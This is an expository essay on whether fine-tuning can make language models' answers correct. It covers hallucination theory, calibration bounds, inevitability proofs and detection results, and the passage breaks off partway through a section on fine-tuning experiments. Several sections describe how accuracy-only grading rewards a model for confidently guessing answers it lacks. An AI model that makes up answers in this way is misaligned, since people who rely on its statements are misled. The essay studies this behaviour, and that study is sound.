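# Can fine-tuning make a language model's answers correct?

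## The claim, the objection and what "correct" means

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one piece after another. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are plausible falsehoods stated as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers have tried to remove hallucinations by fine-tuning, which means training the model further after it has learned from a large body of text. Almost since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have argued over whether fine-tuning can do this in general.

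The journalist Craig Smith described the disagreement in *ChatGPT's Hallucinations Could Keep It from Succeeding*, published in IEEE Spectrum in March 2023 (title as listed by Upcarta, 2023). The subheading was "OpenAI says the problem's solvable, Yann LeCun says we'll see" (from the copy of the article's opening in C C's forum post *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected training on human feedback to eliminate hallucinations over time. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought more feedback would not be enough because the fault lay in the underlying architecture, according to Turing Post's *Large language models are making things up*.

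Sutskever explained his reasons at more length in a podcast interview with Smith, automatically transcribed in Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*. Smith complained that a GPT model had credited him with awards he never won. Sutskever answered that a model cannot predict text well without capturing something of the people and events that produced it, so the model already gains the knowledge in the first stage of training. He said that stage is less effective at making the model produce good outputs, which is what human feedback works on. He saw "quite a high chance" that this approach would deal with hallucination completely, but his answer to whether the model would really learn this was "let's find out".

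LeCun made two arguments. In a comment on Smith's article, preserved on Upcarta, he held that AI systems ultimately need grounding in reality and cannot learn from language alone. His other argument is arithmetical, and Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs necessarily err") reproduces the posts in which he made it. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, independently of the others, then an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens stays correct about 37 percent of the time. LeCun granted that training, including human feedback, can reduce $e$, but said it cannot eliminate the problem. The formula depends heavily on independence, since a model may correct an early mistake later in the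 answer. It also explains little about wrong answers that are only a few tokens long, such as a date, for which the point about grounding matters more.

By August 2023 news agencies were reporting the doubts. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, wrote for the Associated Press under a headline that included the words "This isn't fixable". Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, was still optimistic in April 2024, when he told a Fortune conference that a solution would come "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). His reason resembled Sutskever's. He said that a model's confidence correlates well with the truth of its answers before it is trained on human preferences, and that this training undoes the correlation, so developers mainly have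 to preserve it.

Language models were still hallucinating after Habib's forecast date. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models but had not stopped. LeCun also kept his position, telling an audience in April 2026 that human-like machine intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The missed date is evidence against Habib's timing, but it is much weaker evidence for LeCun's diagnosis, since hallucinations may have persisted because developers were rewarding the wrong thing.

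### From predicting text to rewarding answers

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model. At each position in a huge corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computation) to raise the probability of the token that came next. The procedure minimises $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. No term in this sum depends on whether the text is true. OpenAI points out that the statements in the corpus aren't labelled true or false, and that the model is trained only on positive examples of fluent language.

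Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way on different text. According to MIT Technology Review (2022), OpenAI first asked people for examples of good responses to various prompts and trained an initial version of ChatGPT on them. The model learns to imitate the examples token by token. If one example answers a question about somebody's birthday, training raises the probability of that date after that question, whether or not the base model had any information about it.

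In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers and human judges score or compare them. Developers usually use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training favours true answers only to the extent that the judges recognise and prefer them.

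Reinforcement learning on checked answers replaces the predicted approval with a test. A program might compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result, or run a piece of code against a set of tests, and only an answer that passes earns the reward. The model attempts the same problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. This requires questions whose answers somebody can check easily, which rules out many questions about the world.

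### Four properties and one birthday

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the paper behind OpenAI's post. It reports asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, with a request to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers are hallucinations in the sense of plausible falsehoods. Some researchers instead define a hallucination as any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, and by that definition even a lucky guess of the right date would count.

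An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, whatever goes on inside the model. Suppose a model has no information about Kalai's birthday, picks a date at random, states it with complete confidence and happens to be right. The answer is correct, even though nothing in the model supported it, the confidence was unwarranted, and the model should have declined to answer.

Honesty depends on how the answer compares with something inside the model. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests the two separately. It treats what a model's responses consistently support as the model's belief, then compares that belief with the facts to measure accuracy and the model's statement with the belief to measure honesty. Whether models have beliefs is contentious, but for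 our purposes an answer is honest if the model's own state supports it. If the only pages about Kalai in the corpus give the wrong birthday, a model that repeats that date with 99 percent confidence is being honest, but its answer is false. If the corpus is full of such pages, answers given with 99 percent confidence will also be right far less than 99 percent of the time.

Some definitions of honesty are broader. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found many in use and chose one that requires a model both to recognise what it knows and does not know and to express its knowledge faithfully. This definition includes calibration and abstention. It is a reasonable ideal, but it makes the objection harder to test, because a method can improve one part of honesty while damaging another.

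Calibration is the match between probability and frequency. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the true one and $\mathrm{conf}$ for the model's stated or implied confidence. Li and colleagues call a model well calibrated if $P(\hat{y}=y \mid \mathrm{conf}=p)=p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Suppose a model has stored the correct birthdays of many people but has learned to give a random date for each person instead, with a stated 1 in 365 chance of being right. Leap years aside, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet nearly every answer is wrong, none reflects the stored birthdays, and it never declines to answer. Because its confidence is the same for every answer, it also can't be used to separate right answers from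 wrong ones, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate test called selective prediction. Calibration can also work against correctness. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that pretrained models which satisfy a suitable calibration condition must hallucinate on arbitrary facts, meaning those whose truth cannot be determined from the training data.

Abstention is the easiest to produce on its own. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, which is why Kalai and colleagues mention it as a degenerate case, but it never gives a right answer either. When the model's internal state does support a date, the reply is not honest. If we read "I don't know" as a low probability of being right, the model is also miscalibrated on every question it could have answered.

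"Making outputs correct" can therefore mean getting more right answers, or it can mean getting fewer wrong answers stated. OpenAI's post gives figures that pull these apart, from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly better for someone who wants more right answers, but the newer one is much better for someone who wants fewer falsehoods. About 46 percent of the answers the newer model gave were right, against 24 percent for o4-mini. This comparison illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove anything about a training method, because the two models may differ in more than their fine-tuning and OpenAI does not isolate the cause.

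Fine-tuning a model not to make up a date is much easier than fine-tuning it to give the correct one. If Kalai's birthday never appeared in the corpus, feedback on other questions will not supply it. Only a training example that contains the date, or a lookup while the model answers, could do that. But a model can abstain when it is uncertain, and OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable rests on this.

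### The objection as an argument

A philosophical preprint, *Language Without Propositions* (2026), which has not passed peer review, makes a developed case that fine-tuning treats the wrong problem. It starts from a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that in a neural network "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", only blends of things that tend to occur together. From this the paper separates two difficulties. Models lack an internal representation of truth, and nobody supplies them with a reliable source of it. Either could exist without the other. Together with the point about pretraining, they give an argument definite enough to test:

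1. Pretraining rewards likely text, not true text.
2. Fine-tuning can attach a general behaviour only to a difference that the model detects or can learn to detect.
3. No internal state separates facts from plausible falsehoods.
4. The signals used in fine-tuning do not measure truth.

Therefore fine-tuning cannot add correctness in general.

According to premise 3, the model has nothing to detect yet, and according to premise 4, fine-tuning cannot teach it to detect anything. Together they rule out both possibilities that premise 2 leaves open. Premise 1 is a reason to expect premise 3 to hold, but the conclusion doesn't strictly depend on it. A defender of fine-tuning can therefore block the argument by refuting either premise 3 or premise 4, though that would not be enough to show that fine-tuning works. The words "in general" matter because the dispute is over whether training on some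 people's birthdays improves the answers about other people. Everyone agrees that a developer can train Kalai's birthday into a model.

Premise 1 is true. The sum that pretraining minimises depends only on the text, so the objective does not favour a true sentence over a false one that is equally likely in the corpus. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, told Communications of the ACM that models have an incentive to produce plausible text rather than factual text, which is a fair description of the objective. But premise 3 can still be false, because training on such an objective may produce a model that tracks truth. Sutskever made this point, and the philosopher David Chalmers, whom *Language Without Propositions* quotes and disagrees with, similarly suggests that optimal prediction of the next word may require generally true beliefs about the world.

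Premise 2 is close to a truism. The model computes its answer from its internal states, so if it sorts true from false on questions outside the training set, some difference in those states must explain the sorting. A counterexample would be a model that became reliably more accurate on new facts although nothing in its computation distinguished the cases, and it is hard to imagine one. The premise is useful mainly for predicting how trained behaviour will generalise. Suppose a developer trains a model to output "I don't know" for a thousand people whose birthdays it lacks. If the model's internal states differ when a birthday is missing, it can learn to give the same answer for other people whose birthdays it lacks. Otherwise, it can only learn to decline at a certain rate, or in response to some surface cue such as an unusual surname. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the related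 point in 2023 that example answers can teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when, according to The Decoder. He looked to reinforcement learning to teach it when, and thought this feasible because models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they have the answer.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. *Language Without Propositions* supports it partly with evidence from edits to trained models. In one experiment it cites, a correction that made a model name Windhoek as the capital of Namibia also lowered the probability of "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. The paper concludes that models have no dedicated place for storing a fact together with its truth value. That may well be so, but it is a weaker result than premise 3, because a model's states could differ between true and false statements even if no such place exists. If facts share weights, changing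 one will disturb others whether or not the states differ in this way.

Premise 3 is also ambiguous. A model might have a state that distinguishes what it has firmly learned from what it is guessing, without having one that distinguishes true from false. The first kind of state would be enough for a question about Kalai's birthday, because the model could abstain whenever it was guessing. It would not help with the myth that humans use only a tenth of their brains, which appears in large bodies of text more often than its correction does, according to a study that *Language Without Propositions* cites. So evidence that models can distinguish what they have learned from what they have not would refute premise 3 for one large class of hallucinations, but not for popular errors.

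To look for a refutation of premise 3, researchers train probes, small classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe that scores well on the dataset it was trained on proves little, since it may have picked up the topic or the phrasing. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) proposes stricter conditions. A detector should beat naive classifiers that use only features of the training set, and should be compared with simple linear probes. Researchers should train or tune it on one dataset and evaluate it on another. A supposed truth circuit should also obey logic, so that negating a statement flips the verdict, and the method should try to locate the error in an answer. The paper's authors knew of no method based purely on internal activations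 that anyone had evaluated this way. A detector that met all of these conditions would be strong evidence against premise 3. One that met only some of them could still be enough for fine-tuning to use within a limited domain.

Premise 4 fails as a universal claim, because a reward for checked answers in mathematics does measure whether the final answer is right. The premise is much more plausible for human feedback on obscure facts. A judge who sees "15 June" cannot tell whether the date is right without looking it up, and if judges like definite answers, the training will favour them. Refuting the premise for facts about the world would take a training signal that tracks whether answers are true, and a gain on questions that the training did not cover. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some theoretical reason to think that such signals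 could matter. In its mathematical framework, a detector that learns only from true statements typically cannot pick out hallucinations, but the task becomes tractable once the detector also gets labelled falsehoods. Fine-tuning can supply these labels, which pretraining does not. The result leaves open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether noisy labels, such as those from human judges, would be enough.

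Training on a signal that measures truth may still encourage a model to make up answers. Kalai and colleagues consider the usual way of grading models, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining has an expected score of zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score however small $p$ is, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Training on that grade would reward giving more right answers, but it would also reward making up dates.

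## Why predicting text produces plausible falsehoods

The pretraining objective rewards likely text rather than true text (Premise 1), but this alone doesn't explain why a model would write falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even a model trained only on true sentences will write false ones about some kinds of fact. The article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and succeeds an OpenAI preprint. They also argue that accuracy scores reward guessing, but that concerns the later stages of training.

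Many possible models never err, so the theorem has to be about models that have learned to predict reasonably well from a large but finite corpus. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues' examples of models that never err include one that always writes "I don't know", one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus, and one whose probabilities exactly match the source of the corpus. The first two are very bad at predicting new text, and the third would need a prohibitive amount of data.

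### From writing to classifying

We split a finite set of plausible texts into the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. For a question about one person's birthday, $V$ contains the right date and "I don't know", and $E$ contains the 364 wrong dates. Let $p$ be the distribution the corpus comes from and $\hat p$ the distribution the base model has learned. We assume the corpus is error-free, so $p(E)=0$. The model's error rate is $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(E)$, the probability that a text it writes is an error.

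Now imagine a pile of texts, half of them drawn from $p$ and half drawn uniformly at random from $E$. The task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", is to label each text in the pile as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and an error otherwise. The threshold is a natural one, since $1/|E|$ is the probability of each error in the random half of the pile. The rule amounts to asking whether the text is more likely to have come from the model's picture of the corpus or from the random errors. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the fraction of the pile that the rule labels wrongly. The theorem is that, for any model,

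$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta = |\hat p(T)-p(T)|$ measures miscalibration, where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold.

The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelled text separately. If the rule labels an error as valid, that text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the rule labels a valid text as an error, the corpus puts some probability on texts below the threshold, and a calibrated model must put the same total there, to within $\delta$. Very little of that total can fall on valid texts, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at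 most $1/|E|$, so the rest falls on errors.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the source of the corpus would always give the person's correct date, but the corpus doesn't include it, and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets $1/365$, just under the threshold of $1/364$, so the rule labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the examples, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=1/2$. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta=0$. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1-2/364$, or 99.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is $364/365$, or 99.7 percent.

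### Why pretraining makes the calibration term small

The theorem would have little force if pretrained models usually had a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they do not. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The pretraining loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over texts from the corpus, changes by

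$$-p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

The derivative of this at $s=1$ is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss, and training has not reached a minimum. So if the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, and training works, $\delta$ ends up small.

Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would also have $\delta=0$ without having learned anything. This kind of calibration compares how often the model and the corpus source produce texts of a certain kind, so unlike calibration of stated confidence, it doesn't require asking the model how sure it is.

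The direct evidence is weaker than the argument. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's 2023 chart for GPT-4, which shows that the base model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model after reinforcement learning is less so. Kalai and Vempala, who reproduce the same chart in their 2024 paper, caution that it shows calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the generative calibration that the theory needs. Generative calibration is hard to measure because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

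The argument does not depend on the model writing one token at a time, because any probability distribution over whole texts is mathematically equivalent to a series of next-token probabilities. This separates the theorem from LeCun's argument that errors accumulate with length. An architecture that produced whole answers at once would be under the same pressure if developers trained it to match the distribution of text.

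### Facts that appear once

The theorem only connects two error rates. It becomes informative when we know that the classification task is hard, and for some facts the task is impossible. Kalai and colleagues model these as arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Learning a thousand people's birthdays therefore doesn't help with the next person's. For any given question, the corpus contains the answer with some probability and otherwise contains "I don't know".

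The theorem for this case uses the singleton rate. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once among the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With probability at least 99 percent, any training algorithm produces a model with

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

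where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

The paper's own summary is that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The errors need not be on the birthdays that appear once, since the model may have memorised all of those. Their share matters because, as Alan Turing found, the share of a sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people it mentions once, then roughly a fifth of further statements from the same source would be about people it never mentions. A calibrated model has to produce such statements about as often as the source would, and it can only guess the dates.

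Training cannot depend on the answer to a question that the corpus never answers, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats such answers as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever rule the model uses to label answers to such a question, its expected misclassification rate is one half, the same as guessing by coin toss. Doubling this gives the whole share of unseen facts, and the remaining terms allow for unlucky samples.

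Suppose that the singleton rate is 20 percent, there are 100 million training examples, each question has 364 wrong dates, and calibration is perfect. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35+6\ln 10^8}{10^4} \;\approx\; 0.20-0.0055-0.0146 \;\approx\; 0.18 .$$

With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8 percent. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the formula gives no guarantee. The bound is weak for small corpora because its allowance for unlucky samples is generous and shrinks slowly as $N$ grows, not because smaller corpora lead to fewer hallucinations. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is, with 99 percent probability, no higher than $\mathrm{sr} - \mathrm{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt N$. In our example that is about 20 percent with 100 million examples and 21 percent with one million. So the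 theory places the best achievable error rate for a calibrated model between about 18 and 20 percent at the larger size, and between about 8 and 21 percent at the smaller size.

These figures illustrate the formula and are not predictions for any real model. $N$ is the number of examples of the relevant kind, such as questions about birthdays with their responses, not the number of tokens in the corpus. The theorem also assumes that each person accounts for the same share of users' questions as of the questions in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their general theorem unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher when it fails. That seems right, since a user is more likely to need help with an obscure person than with Einstein.

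Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the bound, without questions or abstentions. Their example was a post saying that somebody had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If about half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. Their version assumes that, after training, no unseen claim is much more probable than the others. This assumption fails if people's lunches are predictable, and a model could then learn their habits and hallucinate less. Kalai and Vempala also argue that larger corpora may not solve the problem, because in many kinds of data that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however much data one collects.

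According to the Nature article, follow-up experiments that Miao and Kearns published in 2026 largely support the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### Spelling, capitals and references

The theory predicts that base models will make some kinds of error much more often than others. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" even in sentences it has never seen. The misclassification rate is low, so the bound allows a low error rate. A model can't work out one country's capital from another's, but the corpus repeats each capital many times. The singleton rate is therefore close to zero and the bound is uninformative, and models in fact rarely get capitals wrong. Unless the person is famous, a birthday follows no pattern and is seldom repeated. Many appear only once, in an obituary, so the theory predicts more errors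 about them.

A model can also err because it is badly suited to the task. In ten independent trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1. Counting letters follows a pattern that can be learned, but models receive text as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters awkward to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Training looks much more promising for this kind of error, because the question already contains the information needed to answer it.

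Invented references to books and papers are harder for the theory to explain. Publishers, authors and indexes all repeat a paper's title, so the singleton rate for titles should be low, but false references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and suggest that neural networks store titles poorly and that a database built from the same training data would be more reliable. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton rate explains only part of what people call hallucination. The theorem also does not cover popular myths, because it assumes a corpus without errors.

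### What abstention changes

The result applies to models that are calibrated to the distribution of text, which base models roughly are. Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates, built from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers what it can look up or compute, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3+8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

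A model can escape the lower bound by abstaining. In the example of the single missing birthday, suppose the model answers "I don't know" with probability 1. That reply is above the threshold, so the model puts all of its probability on texts in $T$. The source of the corpus would have given the date, so it puts no probability on $T$. Hence $\delta=1$, the lower bound drops below zero, and the model's error rate is zero. The model has become better at answering the question by becoming worse at predicting text. Developers make this trade when they fine-tune a model to abstain, and the Nature article explicitly says that models should be poorly calibrated in this sense after such training. They could still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, since a model that abstains on half of all questions may be right on 90 percent of those it answers with 90 percent confidence.

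Adding abstentions to the corpus does not have the same effect. The theorem already allows for a corpus with many instances of "I don't know". A calibrated model learns to abstain at the rate found in the corpus, but the writer of a web page abstains because they don't know the date, which has little to do with whether the model has learned it.

The theory also bears on premise 3, that no internal state separates facts from plausible falsehoods. A model's hallucinations do not establish that premise, because a model can have such a state and still hallucinate. The supplement constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data. On a question it has not seen, it abstains at the same rate as the corpus and otherwise picks a date at random. This model perfectly separates what it has learned from what it is guessing, but it still guesses because good prediction requires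 it. Changing one line, so that it always abstains on unseen questions, would remove every error. The only right answers lost would be lucky guesses, about 1 in 365 of its guesses at birthdays. Kalai and Vempala similarly expect that even an ideal, superintelligent model would hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy.

So for arbitrary facts, the errors would remain even if the data were perfect, which is more than the objection needs from premise 1. But this gives little support to premise 3. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks keep track of what they have learned, as the constructed model does.

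### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers have argued for a much stronger conclusion, that hallucination is unavoidable. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. According to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), the result covers every computable language model, whatever its architecture, training data, learning algorithm or prompts. A corollary is that no such model can prevent itself from hallucinating. If this applied to ordinary questions, neither fine-tuning nor anything else developers do to the model alone could make all its answers correct.

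The proof works in a formal world where the truth is a function that assigns one correct output to each input. It uses a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation. It lists all the models in some class and all the possible inputs, then defines the truth so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) describes a second proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, which rests on the same kind of argument. That proof uses the halting problem, which is that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

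The result depends mainly on two features of this set-up. The first is that each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a mistake unless it happens to be that output. By this standard the program with the database and the calculator hallucinates nearly all the time, whereas by Kalai and colleagues' standard it never does. The two papers' results conflict only because they use the word "hallucinate" differently. The second feature is that a single wrong output is enough for a model to count as hallucinating. The proof shows that there is some truth function and some input on which the model fails, but not that anybody would ever ask that question, or that failures are common. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about a simpler argument, that any model that gives every string a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability. This hardly matters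 if the probability is tiny, so we need to know the rate.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their result does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities, and it gives little insight into probabilities because it assumes a deterministic truth. Remembering a birthday is well within those capabilities. The proof does rule out a model that answers every possible question correctly, and some questions are out of reach, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message. But the objection to fine-tuning is about ordinary facts and plausible falsehoods, and the inevitability proofs add almost nothing to it. The singleton bound is more useful because it gives a rate and identifies the facts at risk.

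### What labelled errors add

Feedback can supply labelled falsehoods, which pretraining does not. Karbasi, Montasser, Sous and Velegkas make a theoretical case in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that such labels matter for a detector, a program that has to decide whether a language model hallucinates.

Their framework has a list of possible worlds, each a set of true statements. The detector receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, without being told which world it is. It can also check whether the model would assert a given statement. After each true statement, it outputs a verdict on whether everything the model asserts is true, and it succeeds if its verdicts are eventually right and stay right. The main theorem is that a detector can succeed for every world on the list and every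 model exactly when the actual world can be identified from its true statements alone. Research on language learning going back to E. Mark Gold in 1967 has shown that very few collections of worlds allow this.

An example in the style of Gold's work shows the difficulty. Suppose a model asserts every statement in an endless numbered list. Either all of them are true, or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$. The detector has seen statements 1 to 1,000, and for a long time it sees nothing but repeats. Sooner or later it must conclude that the rest are false, because otherwise it would be wrong forever in the world where the truth stops at 1,000. Then statement 1,001 appears, and the detector has to change its mind. If all the statements are true, this can go on without end, and the detector never settles. (The paper's own example, in which world $i$ consists of the multiples of $i$,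 doesn't seem to illustrate the point, because the smallest number shown so far will eventually be $i$ and give the world away.)

Detection is possible if the detector receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports that the model does not hallucinate until it receives a statement labelled false that the model would assert. From then on, it reports that the model hallucinates. In the example, statement 1,001 eventually appears with the label false, and the detector confirms that the model asserts it and reports that the model hallucinates. This procedure works for any countable list of worlds.

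Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback. It gives some support, because it shows that labelled errors can carry information that no amount of true text provides. But the positive result assumes that the detector eventually gets a correct label for every possible statement, so the detector never has to generalise from labelled statements to new ones. The theorem therefore does not answer the worry raised by premise 3, which is about generalising. The detector also gives one verdict on the whole model, whereas fine-tuning requires knowing which answers are wrong.

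Actual labels are also less reliable than the theorem assumes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares human labels with labels from seven language models and some simpler automated methods, on a sample of 900 question-and-answer pairs. The automated methods agreed with a human annotator substantially less than two human annotators agreed with each other. Methods that check an answer strictly against a reference text tended to mark true answers as hallucinations, because they penalised correct details that the reference did not mention. Training on such labels might teach a model to leave out true information.

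Even perfect labels help little with arbitrary facts. If a judge marks "15 June" as wrong for Kalai's birthday, 364 other dates remain, and the label gives no information about anyone else's birthday. Labelled errors can be much more informative where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling or letter counting. From feedback on some people's birthdays, a model could learn when to abstain about other people's, but not the dates themselves. By premise 2, this requires some internal sign that a date is missing.

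## What supervised fine-tuning on correct answers teaches

The most direct way to try to make a model's answers correct is to train it on correct answers. Premise 4, that the signals used in fine-tuning do not measure truth, doesn't apply here, because somebody has checked every example. But if Premise 2 is right, and fine-tuning can attach a general behaviour only to a difference that the model detects or can learn to detect, then what the model learns from correct answers depends on what it can find in common between them, which may not be that they are true.

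In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that fine-tuning on true answers can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, he described the base model as a kind of graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the pretraining corpus contained that fact, the model only learns to output what it already has. Another example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the corpus did not contain that title, the example teaches the model to give a title it hasn't learned, even though the answer is true.

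Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument by describing two possible effects of training a model on an answer it lacks. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not much use, since the aim is to improve answers to other questions. Or the training may generalise, and the model learns to make up answers. Example refusals can cause the opposite problem, because an "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows. Goldberg expected both problems when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's output, because the two models have stored different facts.

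Whoever writes the examples can look up the film's title but cannot look up whether a particular model has stored it. Because models differ in what they have stored, the same example may suit one and harm another.

Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so it can add "Solo" to the stored facts, as the trainer intends. The second was that OpenAI's 2022 results showed models hallucinating less after supervised fine-tuning. Those results came from tasks such as summarising, where a hallucination is a detail that the supplied text does not contain, so they are weak evidence about recall from memory. The first objection was more serious, and only an experiment could settle it.

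### A controlled test of new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Schulman's argument in a controlled experiment. They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions that it had to answer from memory, such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

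- Highly known (24 percent): the most probable answer was right every time.
- Maybe known (23 percent): it was right some of the time.
- Weakly known (17 percent): it was never right, but a sampled answer sometimes was.
- Unknown (36 percent): none of the 170 answers was right.

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of questions the model couldn't already answer. Every question was paired with its true answer. They trained a copy of the model on each set for up to 50 passes through the data, by which time it had learned every example. Then they tested it on other questions. The training answers didn't help with these, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They used its accuracy as a stand-in for how often it hallucinated.

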